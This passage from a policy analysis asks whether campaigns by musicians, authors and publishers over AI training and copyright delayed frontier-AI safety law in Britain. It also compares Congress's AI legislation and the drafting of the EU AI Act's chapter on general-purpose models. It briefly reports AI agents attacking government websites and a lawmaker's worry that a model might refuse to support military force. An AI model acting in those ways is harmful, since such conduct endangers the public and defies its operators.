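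Members of the Lords were more willing to say which issues mattered most. In February 2024, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee accused the government in *Large language models and generative AI* of having "pivoted too far towards a narrow focus on high-stakes AI safety". The committee had "even deeper concerns" about ministers' commitment to fair play on copyright. It said some technology firms were using copyrighted works without permission and making a great deal of money.

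This document comes closer to reframing than any other parliamentary document from the period. In it, members told the government that it was doing too little about copyright and worrying too much about another AI problem. They wanted ministers to settle the copyright dispute, with new legislation if necessary, and to give rightsholders a way to check whether a developer had used their work.

The committee wanted ministers to shift their attention from safety mainly to economic growth and immediate security, rather than to copyright. Under the heading of rebalancing, it asked for a more positive view of AI's opportunities, with help for computing power, skills and companies founded by university researchers. It also wanted more attention to near-term dangers such as cyberattacks, terrorism, child abuse material and disinformation. It addressed copyright in a separate recommendation.

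The committee also supported a central part of the frontier-risk agenda. It called for mandatory safety tests for high-risk, high-impact models and said that relying on a few firms' voluntary promises would be "naïve". It defined a catastrophe as more than 1,000 deaths in Britain and tens of billions in financial damage. It thought such an event unlikely within three years, but noted that there were no agreed warning signs and called this an intelligence blind spot that needed immediate attention. It dismissed only fears of a threat to all human life, which it considered exaggerated and a distraction.

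The two subjects got nearly equal space. The chapter on copyright takes up about seven pages, and the sections on catastrophe, the uncontrolled spread of models and existential risk together take up about five.

The committee heard from 41 expert witnesses, read over 900 pages of written submissions, met small businesses and visited Google. It argued that Britain should support rather than stifle innovation, citing Google, Meta, Microsoft, the American venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, an Oxford research institute and a market research body. AI companies had a clear interest in that conclusion, although the committee also warned ministers against letting the companies capture the regulators.

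The choice of committee and timescale made the inquiry's conclusions more likely from the start, and may explain as much of the report as the creators' campaign does. The Lords appoints this committee to cover media, digital matters and the creative industries, so any inquiry it held into language models would probably cover copyright. The committee also chose to look only three years ahead, although many people who feared loss of control expected the danger to come later.

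Ministers offered something on both demands in their response to the white paper consultation, published days after the committee's report. But in May 2024 the committee's chair, Tina Stowell, wrote to the technology secretary to complain that the government still would not take a clear position on copyright. The Lords debated the report in November, after Labour had replaced the Conservatives in office and a month before the new government opened its copyright consultation.

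The Commons science committee continued to press on both subjects in its final report, also in May 2024. It worried that some developers had not let the AI Safety Institute test their models before release, and it wanted ministers to end the stalemate between AI companies and rightsholders. The committee's attention to both subjects counts against the idea that concern about copyright was pushing frontier risk out of Parliament.

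### What became federal law

Congress passed more AI law than the failed bills suggest, but little of it dealt with either of these disputes. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Exploring AI legislation in Congress with AGORA* examines 147 documents that Congress enacted between January 2020 and March 2025, drawn from a database of AI laws and policies. A document can be a whole law or an AI-related section of a longer one, so the number of separate acts was much smaller.

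About three quarters of the documents (111) come from the National Defense Authorization Acts, the annual bills that set defence policy. Congress regards these as bills it has to pass, so they attract amendments. The other 36 documents come from 19 laws, some mainly about subjects such as energy conservation or airports. Tikhonovsky calls the AI provisions in the December 2024 defence act the first from that Congress, but the database also includes several from the previous year's act.

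Narayanan and Subbu Rathinam (2025) found that most of the documents commission studies, assess AI's effects, fund research or training, bring organisations together or call for further guidance. Very few set performance requirements for AI systems. More promote or study AI than deal with its risks or harms.

When Congress did address risk, it focused most often on security, followed by reliability and safety. According to the Emerging Technology Observatory, the safety category includes military systems that must operate without GPS and a review of ways to protect against biological attacks that use AI. That review is close to what frontier-risk groups wanted, but it does not require developers to test anything.

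Performers could find something similar in a law that funds research into detecting manipulated images and recordings. The law helps investigators identify fakes but gives actors no right to stop them. The published analysis does not list copyright among the main risks or harms.

Congress legislated on AI for the armed forces but passed little law on either copyright or frontier risk. This suggests that copyright did not take frontier risk's place in federal law, but the evidence is only indirect, because a dispute can use up lawmakers' time without producing a law. The defence act with the largest share of the AI documents was the act for the 2023 financial year, which became law in December 2022, before the Human Artistry Campaign or the pause letter existed.

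Congress acted on likenesses in May 2025, just after the period the analysis covers. The Take It Down Act made it a crime to publish someone's intimate images without their consent, including images made with AI. It was mainly meant to protect victims of online sexual abuse, and it did not give performers the general right over digital replicas that they had asked for.

*AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025* (2025), from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, describes the race with China as Congress's dominant concern about AI. The defence act signed that December had another 37 sections on AI, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory.

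Members' worries were still as varied as they had been in Altman's hearing. At a House roundtable in April 2026, according to an account published by Rep. Min's office, one member asked whether it should be illegal for AI to make pornographic images of real people. Another feared that federal workers were giving chatbots sensitive data, and a third feared that a model with moral objections might stop American forces from using lethal force.

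## Did the copyright dispute hold up Britain's law on frontier AI?

In June 2025 British ministers decided to deal with AI safety and copyright in a single future bill. Eighteen months later they had introduced no such bill, and the business secretary was arguing that a British law could not make the risks of advanced AI go away. The musicians and publishers who beat the government on copyright probably delayed the law on frontier AI somewhat, without meaning to. But ministers had already postponed it before they linked it to copyright, and they later gave other reasons for doing without it.

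### Rightsholders win the first round

Britain's 2014 copyright exception for text and data mining covered only non-commercial research. The June 2022 plan to extend it to any purpose would have covered companies training commercial AI models. ChatGPT would not be released for another five months, and few people outside the affected industries noticed the plan.

Publishers, record companies and picture agencies campaigned against the plan through the autumn. Some already sold licences for data mining and did not want to allow it for free. On 17 January 2023 the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee called on ministers to pause the plan and first study its effect on the creative industries. On 1 February the science minister, George Freeman, told MPs that the government would not go ahead with the plan.

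The government changed its mind within two weeks, so ministers probably wanted to drop the idea before the committee gave them a reason to. Britain was also on its third prime minister since the announcement, and new ministers find it easy to drop a predecessor's idea. Whatever the reason, the reversal cannot have delayed a law on frontier AI, because nobody in government was planning one. The pause letter and the extinction statement had not yet been published.

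Ministers then asked AI companies and rightsholders to settle the matter themselves. The Intellectual Property Office brought them together to write a voluntary code of practice on training, and the government said it might legislate if they could not agree on one. In February 2024 the government announced that they had failed to agree, but it did not legislate.

Neither side had much reason to compromise, because AI companies could train their models in countries with looser rules, and rightsholders already had the law they wanted and mainly lacked a way to find out who was copying their work. When Labour took office in July 2024, the government still had no policy on AI and copyright, despite a consultation, a reversal and a failed negotiation.

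### A short bill for a handful of companies

Until 2025, British policy on frontier AI developed separately from the copyright dispute. Rishi Sunak, the prime minister who hosted the Bletchley summit in November 2023, set up the AI Safety Institute to test the most capable models but did not want to rush into regulation. The institute therefore had no legal power to make developers hand over a model. Rowe reports in *MPs on AI* that the Commons science committee asked the next government to name the developers that had withheld models despite what they had agreed at the summit.

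Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models. In the King's Speech that July, ministers made a vaguer promise to seek suitable legislation, and their list of bills for the session did not include one on AI.

The best description of what they had in mind comes from Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024), a position paper that the think tank wrote after consulting companies, academics and campaigners. Citing media reports, it gave the planned bill two aims:

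- make the safety commitments that AI companies had already accepted voluntarily legally binding
- turn the AI Safety Institute, then part of a government department, into a separate public body.

Sixteen companies had made such commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. They promised to assess the risks of their models, decide in advance which risks would be intolerable, explain how they would stay below those thresholds, and have a procedure for models that exceeded them. The Tony Blair Institute paper called this a sensible start but warned that some of the promises would be hard to turn into law. Each company could keep its promise by using its own definition of intolerable risk, but a court would need to know what the company had to do.

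This bill did not cover copyright. The contributors listed intellectual-property infringement among the problems that existing regulators lacked the resources to handle, but wrote that "not everything has to go into this first bill". They wanted ministers to publish a wider strategy for AI legislation alongside it, so that other groups could see when their concerns would be addressed. They also objected to the name "AI bill", which they thought would lead people to expect more than the bill contained, and suggested "frontier-AI safety bill" instead.

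They also advised ministers not to rush. There was no consensus on which risks were most pressing, and researchers were still working out how to test for them. This was reasonable advice in September 2024, but delay left the bill vulnerable to later events.

In November 2024 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said he would legislate in the coming year. Donald Trump won the American presidential election the same week. By February 2025 anonymous Labour sources had told the *Guardian* that ministers would not publish the bill before the summer, to try to please the new administration, according to TechRepublic's *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill to Appease Trump Camp*. Chi Onwurah, who chaired the Commons science committee, objected to the delay.

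The anonymous sources' account fits what the government was doing in public, though they may have had their own reasons for blaming Washington. At a summit in Paris that February, the American vice-president, JD Vance, attacked "excessive" regulation of AI. Britain then joined the United States in refusing to sign the summit's declaration, which several other countries endorsed. The government also renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute that month. *UK government expected to delay AI bill to align with the US* (2025), a note from the law firm Lewis Silkin, treats the refusal to sign and the delay to the bill as part of one strategic choice.

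At this point the safety bill was already late, and copyright was still a separate subject with its own consultation. The delay had therefore begun for another reason, and linking the two later could at most have lengthened it.

### Copyright takes over the data bill

Many creators thought AI companies should have to ask before using their work. Under the opt-out in Labour's December 2024 plan, a photographer would instead have to find and refuse every company. The plan was only a consultation, so there was nothing to vote on, but a suitable bill was already in the Lords, where sympathetic peers could vote on it.

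The Data (Use and Access) Bill covered matters such as data sharing and digital identity checks, and replaced a Conservative bill that had failed to pass before the 2024 election. Beeban Kidron, a film director and independent member of the Lords, proposed adding protection for creators whose work companies used to train AI without permission or payment. Peers agreed, but the government removed the change at committee stage in the Commons, according to DecisionMarketing's *Data reforms inch closer but Govt fails to defuse AI row*.

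Kidron then concentrated on transparency, with amendments that would have made ministers require AI companies to disclose which copyrighted works they used. A rightsholder who cannot tell whether a company copied a book has little chance of selling it a licence or suing it. BCLP's *AI and copyright* reports that peers passed one version by 287 votes to 118 in May 2025. It also quotes Kidron's complaint that creators were having to build AI for free and "then rent it back from those who stole it".

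When the two Houses disagree about a bill, they send it back and forth until one gives way, a process known as ping-pong. On 22 May Kyle asked MPs to reject the latest Lords amendment, 49D. It would have required ministers to lay draft regulations before Parliament within six months of publishing a report on copyright and AI. MPs rejected it. Their only official reason, according to the House of Lords' *Data (Use and Access) Bill* (2025), was that it "would involve charges on public funds". The Commons has the final say on public money, and by convention peers do not insist on an amendment that MPs have rejected on this ground, though they can propose a different one.

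Kyle went beyond the official reason in the debate, telling MPs that he had once believed an opt-out could bring the two sides together but now accepted that it could not. The government did not formally drop the plan for another ten months, but Kyle, its main sponsor, had stopped defending it.

The debate on AI and copyright was long. The transcript in Westminster Brief's *Data (Use and Access) Bill* (2025) contains 65 contributions from 21 speakers. When the bill returned to the Lords on 2 June, AI and copyright was the "single remaining issue", and another 21 speakers took part. Westminster Brief also reproduces the next day's Commons debate, in which a minister complained that the bill "was never intended to be about artificial intelligence, intellectual property and copyright".

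Peers gave way on 11 June, after the bill had gone back and forth between the two Houses for about five weeks. Ministers had promised a progress update within six months and a parliamentary working group. The Act also required them to publish, within nine months, an economic assessment of the four options in the consultation and a report on the use of copyright works in AI development. Hogan Lovells' *UK Data Use and Access Bill copyright clauses finally agreed* notes that the report had to cover ways of enforcing requirements on developers.

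Kidron failed to get her transparency rule, but she and her allies secured a legal deadline of 18 March 2026 for the government to publish something on copyright. No law set a comparable deadline for frontier AI.

The dispute may also have taken ministers' time from other AI policy, because Kyle was responsible for both subjects, but the evidence for this is thin. In May and June 2025 the safety bill was already on hold until the summer, and nobody has published a record of officials putting it aside to deal with Kidron's amendments. The data bill probably mattered more because it showed ministers that creators' supporters in the Lords could add copyright to a bill about data, and so would try to add it to one about AI.

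### Ministers combine safety and copyright

As the data bill dispute was ending in June 2025, Kyle decided to replace the short safety bill with a comprehensive AI bill, covering both safety and copyright, in the next session of Parliament. A session begins with a King's Speech and usually lasts about a year, but the session then under way had no fixed end. The next King's Speech was in May 2026, so the decision delayed the safety rules by at least most of a year.

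In a speech on 10 June, reproduced by Westminster Brief, the minister leading for the government in the Commons said that a proper compromise on copyright would need "all the bits of the jigsaw" and that it made no sense to put one of them into the data bill. He compared the task to the Digital Economy Act of 2010, for which the government had first written a white paper and then taken a bill through both Houses.

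He was talking about the parts of a copyright settlement, such as transparency, and his argument about those is fairly persuasive. A duty to disclose training data is more useful to an author if the law also specifies what happens after the disclosure. But it doesn't follow that testing models for dangerous abilities has to be part of the same settlement. A company can let the AI Security Institute examine a model before anyone decides whether novelists should have to opt out of its training data.

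Ministers nevertheless had some good reasons to combine copyright and frontier AI safety in one bill. A promise of copyright legislation may have helped persuade peers to let the data bill pass. One large bill also takes fewer places in the government's programme than two small ones. Combining them could have helped the safety rules too, since peers had just turned out in large numbers for a bill with copyright transparency in it, and safety rules in such a bill might have passed almost unnoticed.

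The disadvantage was that ministers now needed an answer on copyright before they could introduce rules on safety. They wanted one that both creators and AI companies would accept, but three years of plans and negotiations had failed to produce it. The short bill had depended mainly on the government's willingness to annoy a few American companies and, perhaps, the White House, and the comprehensive bill also needed a copyright settlement.

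Liz Kendall replaced Kyle as technology secretary in September 2025. In December, MPs held a debate on AI safety, but the responding minister began with the country's prosperity. According to Parallel Parliament's *AI Safety* (2025), he promised AI growth zones in Wales, Oxfordshire and the north-east of England, and more computing power for researchers. This extract gives some idea of what the government most wanted to talk about, but it does not prove that he was avoiding AI safety, because he was partly answering another MP's question about growth.

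### What the Financial Times reported in March 2026

The claim that copyright pushed the AI bill into 2027 comes from a *Financial Times* report of early March 2026, which PYMNTS summarises in *UK Government Delays Planned AI Copyright Reforms After Creative Industry Backlash* (2026). Someone who knew of the government's plans said copyright was "going to be kicked down the road". People briefed on the process said officials no longer expected an AI bill in May's King's Speech, and that any changes to policy or the law might have to wait until the following year.

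This evidence is weaker than later retellings suggest. The PYMNTS summary doesn't report any source linking the copyright decision to the absence of safety rules, though readers will naturally infer a link because it mentions the decision and the missing bill together. Its sources were all anonymous, and they described a government reassessing its options on copyright. A bill meant to contain a copyright settlement could hardly go ahead without one, so it is reasonable to infer that copyright held up the comprehensive bill, but this doesn't explain why ministers didn't go back to the short one.

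The official report came out on 18 March, the last day the Act allowed. City AM's *Government drops AI copyright opt-out plan after industry backlash* reports that Kendall acknowledged respondents had "overwhelmingly rejected" the opt-out plan and said the government "no longer has a preferred option". Ministers promised more work on labelling AI-generated content, transparency and a licensing marketplace, and planned a consultation on digital replicas. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard called the result "a pause and reset".

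Rightsholders had now defeated two governments of different parties on the same subject. They had the Lords' help both times, and the second time they also had demonstrations, film producers and a silent album that musicians released in protest. But they did not get the licensing requirement they had asked for, or the right to see what companies had used. The existing law remained, and they still had difficulty enforcing it.

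AI companies did not get their copyright exception either. The deputy head of Startup Coalition, a lobby group for young technology companies, told City AM that the lack of a clear way forward was disappointing. The impasse was better for rightsholders than for AI developers, and worst for people who wanted a frontier safety law, because they had no existing law to fall back on.

As predicted, the King's Speech on 13 May 2026 included no AI bill, long or short. Jones (2026), in *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill*, lists planned bills on cybersecurity, health data, digital identity and facial recognition, among other subjects. The government evidently had room in its programme for digital legislation.

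### A new prime minister and a familiar answer

Keir Starmer's position was already weak when the King delivered that speech. Plans for a safety law lapsed in Starmer's last months as prime minister, and by the Labour conference in September 2026 Andy Burnham had replaced him. Burnham promised to put AI "centre stage" when Britain took over the presidency of the G20 group of major economies, and to work towards a global code.

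The case for a law had become easier to make by then. AI agents from American companies had attacked or tried to attack government websites in several countries, and an Anthropic researcher had publicly resigned over safety. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was not persuaded. He said at the conference that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities.

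Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, reports that he said Britain lacked the energy and data centres to build such a system, and that copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in the country anyway. So he was not going to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", he said.

Lawyers who commented on the claim thought it was exaggerated. Training on unlicensed work can infringe copyright, but it is unlikely to be a crime, and the owner usually has to sue. A developer that trains on licensed work or its own material breaks no law by doing so, however dangerous the resulting model may be.

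The argument has a larger gap, which is clear from the court case that came closest to testing the point. Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued Stability AI in London over the training of an image generator. Getty had to drop the training claim because it accepted there was no evidence the training had taken place in Britain. An American or Chinese company can likewise train a model at home and then offer it to British users, who face the same danger from a cyberattack as if the model had been trained in Manchester.

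A minister's reliance on copyright law as a safeguard is also somewhat ironic, because from December 2024 to March 2026 the government's preferred policy was to relax that law so that companies could train AI in Britain more easily. If Narayan was right, creators had preserved the closest thing Britain had to a ban on frontier development. None of them seems to have campaigned for this reason, and copyright law would be a poor substitute for testing models.

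The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee opened an inquiry a few days later. On 13 October it heard from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns, and then from current representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind. MPs would also examine protections proposed under the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, according to the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

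Supporters of tighter rules also tabled a new clause that month. A new clause lets legislators add a subject to a government bill already before Parliament, without waiting for ministers to introduce a separate one. Kidron had used much the same method for copyright. But amending a bill against ministers' wishes usually takes a majority in at least one House, and she had shown that even a large majority in the Lords might win only a deadline.

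On 18 November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee called for an AI Safety Bill. Its report *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identified ten gaps in Britain's arrangements. Nobody had a legal right of access to models or the power to stop a dangerous release. Companies did not have to report serious incidents, prove that a model was safe before releasing it, or let independent experts check their claims. The AI Security Institute still relied on voluntary cooperation, as it had under Sunak.

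None of the ten gaps concerned copyright. The committee wanted a framework of digital rights as one of five approaches to regulating AI, but it listed its safety measures without first settling who should pay authors. MPs from three parties could therefore describe a frontier law in some detail while the copyright dispute was unresolved, and ministers could have done the same.

Burnham accepted much of the diagnosis. On 30 November he told a committee of MPs that humans had to remain in control of AI, and he quoted an AI Security Institute letter warning that AI's abilities could outpace people's ability to oversee them. The transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) sets out four principles: control at every level, openness from developers about risks and incidents, independent verification, and the use of AI for good. He wanted these principles to start a conversation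 about "global guardrails" at the G20, but he did not announce a bill.

Six days later Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, came close to ruling out an AI law. He said it was "not as easy" as passing a law and seeing the risks go away (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*). He also told the BBC that such a law could cut Britain off from the newest models (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*).

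Reynolds had a point about the limited reach of British law. American and Chinese companies develop most of the leading models, and no British law can stop them from training one. But Parliament can set conditions for selling a product in Britain, as it does for foreign medicines and cars. His worry about losing access is a prediction that AI companies would leave the British market rather than submit to tests. They might, but several already cooperate with the AI Security Institute, and some were telling Burnham privately that governments needed to intervene.

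Seeking international agreement could also delay a British law for a long time if the government waits for the United States and China before legislating. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) supports using the G20 presidency to seek global safeguards against loss of control, but adds that Britain needs the support of both countries.

### How much of the delay copyright can explain

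The bill went through several stages between 2024 and 2026, and copyright is a better explanation for some of them than for others.

| Period | What happened to the frontier law | Could copyright explain it? |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 to February 2025 | Ministers planned a short bill but published no draft | Hardly. Copyright was a separate subject |
| February to June 2025 | Ministers put the bill off until at least the summer | Probably not. Labour sources gave Washington as the reason |
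| June 2025 to March 2026 | The safety rules waited for a comprehensive bill | Yes. Ministers had no copyright policy to put in it |
| March to May 2026 | Ministers left AI out of the King's Speech | In part. They could have returned to the short bill |
| May to December 2026 | Starmer left office, and Burnham's ministers resisted a new law | Only a little. Narayan cited copyright law, but Reynolds cited access to models and the limits of national law |

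American influence is the strongest rival explanation for the delay, because it appears at both the start and the end of the period. In February 2025 ministers reportedly delayed the bill to avoid offending the Trump administration. In December 2026 Reynolds feared that Britain would lose access to models, most of which American companies control, if it passed a law. Between those dates the British government changed its technology secretary, prime minister and copyright policy, but it remained unwilling to act far ahead of the United States.

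This explanation has two weaknesses. The evidence for 2025 comes from unnamed people, and by late 2026 Trump himself was talking about guardrails, a word Burnham borrowed. If fear of Washington had been the only obstacle, ministers should have become bolder as Washington softened. They did at least become more willing to talk about control.

Economic growth was another steady influence. In September 2026, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, from Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, found that the government had focused on the benefits of AI for growth, although it had taken important steps on some risks, especially to national security. The government wants AI companies to build data centres in Oxfordshire, which gives it an obvious reason not to impose the first binding tests on those companies.

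But growth can't explain everything either, because the same priority should have led ministers to push through the copyright exception that AI companies wanted. They gave way on copyright, where peers kept defeating them and creators could claim to speak for an industry worth £146 billion. They faced no comparable defeats over frontier AI. Ministers therefore kept to their growth priority where opposition was weak, which suggests that the creators' success hurt frontier-risk groups less than their own lack of similar strength in Parliament did.

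The change of prime minister accounts for some of the delay in 2026. A leader fighting to keep the job has little time for a complicated bill, and a new one usually reviews the last one's plans. AI policy had also moved to a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade by the autumn. None of this explains why no bill appeared in 2025, when Starmer was secure and had a large majority.

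The short bill may also never have been ready. The Tony Blair Institute paper listed so many unsettled questions, from the definition of "frontier AI" to who should enforce the rules, that a careful department might have needed another year anyway. If so, linking the bill to copyright did some of its damage by giving officials a reason to stop working on those questions. Outsiders can't easily check this because the government never published a draft.

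### If ministers had kept the subjects apart

If Kyle had kept the short bill in June 2025 and promised creators a separate one, the safety rules would have had a real chance of reaching Parliament by the spring of 2026. The session still had eleven months to run, which is enough time to pass a short bill that a government really wants. Ministers would also have lost their best excuse for waiting, and frontier-risk groups could have asked them each month where the bill was.

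Ministers would still have faced the copyright dispute if they had introduced a safety bill. Amendments in the Lords have to be relevant to the bill, but peers had already attached copyright amendments to a bill about data. A rule on disclosing training data would have fitted more easily into a safety bill that made developers disclose information about their models. Safety researchers also had a use for training data disclosure, so Kidron could have argued that her amendment served the bill's purpose.

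Ministers could have reduced this risk by confining the bill to tests and reports by a few named types of company, and by giving it a title as narrow as the Tony Blair Institute had recommended. They could also have gained some allies by accepting a modest disclosure rule. But leaving copyright out of a draft would not have removed it from the politics of AI. Kyle's decision to link the two subjects was therefore partly a response to peers, who had already linked them.

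The events of late 2026 make it less likely that a separate bill would have become law. By then copyright no longer stood in the way of a short bill, and the security services, a committee of MPs and the government's own institute were all giving warnings. Ministers had far more reason to legislate than in 2025, yet they still looked for reasons not to. They would probably have been no more willing in 2025, when they also had a new American president to please.

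That comparison doesn't settle the question, because Burnham's ministers were different people and had the G20 presidency as an alternative. Kyle had promised a law, while Reynolds argued against one. The link to copyright probably removed the chance of a frontier AI bill in the 2025–26 parliamentary year, though American policy and the government's hopes for growth made a strong version unlikely to pass.

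Even if a short bill had passed, it would have done less than the MPs wanted in November 2026. It would have held companies to promises they had largely written themselves and given the AI institute more independence. The reported plan gave the government no power to halt a release, and the Tony Blair Institute paper specifically opposed making the AI institute a regulator. Parliament would probably have needed a second bill before long, and creators would have been ready to press their copyright demands on that one too.

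## How did copyright and systemic-risk duties end up in the same part of the EU AI Act?

The EU AI Act, which became law in 2024, puts copyright and systemic-risk duties in the same chapter. British ministers linked copyright to frontier AI safety in 2025 but then introduced no bill on either. The EU chapter covers general-purpose AI models, the Act's term for models that can perform a wide range of tasks and that companies can build into many products. The copyright duties apply to all of these models, and the systemic-risk duties apply only to the most capable.

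### A bill that sorted AI by its uses

In its April 2021 proposal, the European Commission sorted AI systems by their intended use. It wanted to ban a few uses, such as social scoring, and to place strict duties on high-risk ones, such as screening job applicants. A model with many possible uses had no obvious place in this scheme.

The proposal had no copyright rule for AI training either. The EU had dealt with the main question two years earlier, in a directive with a text and data mining exception. This exception lets anyone with lawful access to a work mine it for any purpose unless the rightsholder has opted out.

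National governments noticed the draft Act's gap on general-purpose AI before ChatGPT existed. France, which chaired the Council's meetings in the first half of 2022, drafted rules for such systems, and officials from the member states discussed them on 17 May, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, French EU Council Presidency defines requirements for general purpose systems*. The Czech government took over the chair in July. On 18 November, twelve days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the member states' ambassadors unanimously agreed to send a text of the Act to ministers (Council of the EU, 2022).

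The Council's text was fairly weak. It would have applied some of the requirements for high-risk systems to general-purpose AI that could be used in such systems, but the Commission would decide how in a later implementing act, according to the European Commission's *Council of EU*. A company could avoid these duties by excluding every high-risk use in its instructions, unless it had good reason to expect misuse. Still, governments had agreed to regulate general-purpose AI before the pause letter or the creators' campaign on the Act, so neither can have started the process.

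### Parliament adds a line on copyright

Creators' organisations first addressed the transparency obligations for certain AI systems that were already in the bill. Federations of authors and performers published a statement on them on 9 February 2023 (European Composer & Songwriter Alliance, *True culture needs originals*, 2023). In April, a German alliance of more than 40 creators' associations wrote to all three EU institutions, calling for protection against generative AI in the Act (Initiative Urheberrecht, *Urheber:innen und Künstler:innen fordern Maßnahmen zum Schutz vor generativer KI*, 2023).

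Members of the European Parliament (MEPs) were then finishing their version, and they added a copyright duty late in the process. Parliament adopted this version on 14 June by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to Curreli's *AI Act enters the final phase of adoption process*. The timing is consistent with a successful campaign, but artists were already suing AI companies, so MEPs may have noticed the problem without the letter.

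Copyright and systemic-risk duties came together in Article 28b, a new article that Parliament had written on foundation models. Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023) notes that its duties applied to these models whatever their risk category. Inside Privacy's *EU Parliament's AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models* lists some of them, including registration in an EU database. In paragraph 4 of Article 28b, MEPs required providers of generative AI to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their use of copyrighted training data.

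Parliament also went further than the Council in regulating the models themselves. According to a comparison by the Council of the EU, MEPs wanted to regulate a model before anyone built it into a product, and to write the requirements into the law instead of leaving them to the Commission.

In the Future of Life Institute's *FLI Position Paper*, Brakel and Uuk (2023) backed Article 28b and asked negotiators to extend it to all general-purpose systems. They wanted outside auditors to certify systems before release, and companies to check who their customers were and how they used the systems. They also wanted to remove the Council's escape clause. They worried about systems that could help small groups develop biological or cyber weapons, and about models with abilities that their developers had not predicted. They did not mention copyright, although Article 28b contained a copyright clause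 by then.

In October 2023 a group of public-interest organisations tried to widen the clause, telling the Spanish government, which by then chaired the Council, that copyright was "not the only prism" for transparency. In COMMUNIA's *Statement on Transparency in the AI Act* they asked for openness about training data whether or not it was protected by copyright. The final Act follows their approach, since the summary has to cover the content used for training and not just the copyrighted part. That makes the summary somewhat more useful to safety researchers, who may want to know whether a dataset included virology papers that anyone is free to copy.

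### Three governments object

Spain proposed a compromise with two levels of duties. According to Open Future's *The EU should not trust AI companies to self-regulate*, all foundation models would carry basic transparency and documentation duties, and only models used at scale would carry heavier ones. Verfassungsblog's *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (2023) reports that the heavier duties for "high-impact" models included attempts to break a model's safeguards before release and outside audits afterwards. Copyright transparency fell under the basic duties. Negotiators could then have kept one level and dropped the other.

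France and Germany wanted to drop both sets of duties. At a meeting on 10 November they asked to remove the rules on foundation models, and Parliament's representatives ended the session early. Kai Zenner, an adviser to the German MEP Axel Voss, said in IAPP's *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure* that when he left the room he would have put the law's chance of passing at "maybe 0% or 10%".

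Nine days later Euractiv (2023) reported on a joint paper in which France, Germany and Italy proposed "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct. Companies would publish technical sheets about their models, including intended uses and the results of studies on bias, according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI, France, Germany and Italy unite to oppose rules*. Governments would create sanctions only after systematic breaches of the codes and a proper study of what had gone wrong.

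The paper would have left most of the Act unchanged. Meyer (2023) explains in *Europe's quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt* that the law would still have covered ChatGPT as an application but not GPT-4, the model underneath it. France itself had drafted general-purpose rules only 18 months earlier. Meyer attributes the change mainly to French and German hopes for two home-grown developers, Mistral and Aleph Alpha. Technology trade associations also objected to the proposed model rules in BSA's *Joint Industry Statement on the EU AI Act* (2023).

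The three governments objected to binding rules on models in general, not to copyright rules in particular. Their plan would have removed the requirements for both a training-data summary and safety tests, so novelists and biosecurity researchers had the same opponents for a few weeks.

### What the creators defended

Within days, on 23 November, 13 federations of writers, translators, actors, musicians, directors and journalists responded with *For an innovation and creator friendly AI Act* (European Writers' Council, 2023). They said they were "deeply alarmed" by attempts to replace meaningful obligations for foundation models with light-touch self-regulation.

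Although that appears to defend the whole chapter, everything they asked for concerned their own work. They wanted AI companies to record and disclose their training data and prove that they had obeyed the law. They also wanted labels on AI-generated content. They argued that without records, existing privacy and copyright law did not have "the slightest chance" of working. They did not ask anyone to test models for dangerous abilities. Record companies and music publishers agreed with them on transparency, according to CMU's *Creator groups call for EU AI Act to retain strong transparency obligations* (2023).

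The next day, a letter from German-speaking authors and translators made a broader argument. In Netzwerk Autorenrechte's *European cultural communities call for human centric and culture-friendly AI regulation #AIACT* (2023), 15 organisations asked Olaf Scholz, Emmanuel Macron and Giorgia Meloni to change their position. They warned of disinformation, discrimination, lost jobs and climate damage as well as theft. They also complained that the three governments' paper had no sanctions for safety incidents, but their examples were breaches of copyright and data protection, missing labels and evasion of ethical standards, where a reader at an AI safety institute would have expected a stolen model or a failed safeguard. The letter is the closest the creators came to a general case against self-regulation, but it did not mention catastrophic risk.

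Other German groups narrowed the dispute further. In its *Stellungnahme zu den KI Transparenzregelungen im AI Act*, SPIO, the film industry's umbrella body, asked Berlin to support the principle of transparency and pointed to paragraph 4 of Parliament's article. After a copyright conference in late November, Initiative Urheberrecht (2023) described the three governments as opposing consistent legal rules on transparency and labelling. These groups reframed a dispute over whether to regulate powerful models at all as one about labels and datasets. However, they did so in press releases to creators and ministers, and the negotiators kept working on both levels of duties.

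By January 2024 negotiators had a deal, but governments could still reject it. Before ambassadors met on 2 February, 44 German creators' associations, joined by publishers, film and music companies and some trade unions, asked the German government to approve the text. In Initiative Urheberrecht's *AI Act* (2024), they called the compromise the "absolute minimum level of protection" for creative workers. In their press release, they described the part of the Act on transparency and licensing by providers of generative AI as vital to the survival of culture and media (Initiative Urheberrecht, 2024).

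On 1 February, in the Society of Audiovisual Authors' *Joint statement* (2024), more than 200 European organisations also asked governments to approve the AI Act as a whole. They described its duties for general-purpose models as a minimum on which to build licensing, and did not mention systemic risk.

Creators campaigned for the whole chapter because it contained the copyright clause they wanted. This still helped the frontier-risk agenda, because an ambassador could not vote for the copyright summary without also voting for model evaluations. Their support for the rest of the chapter was probably fragile. Little in these statements suggests that creators would have refused if France had offered in November 2023 to keep the summary and drop the evaluations.

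### What the safety groups defended

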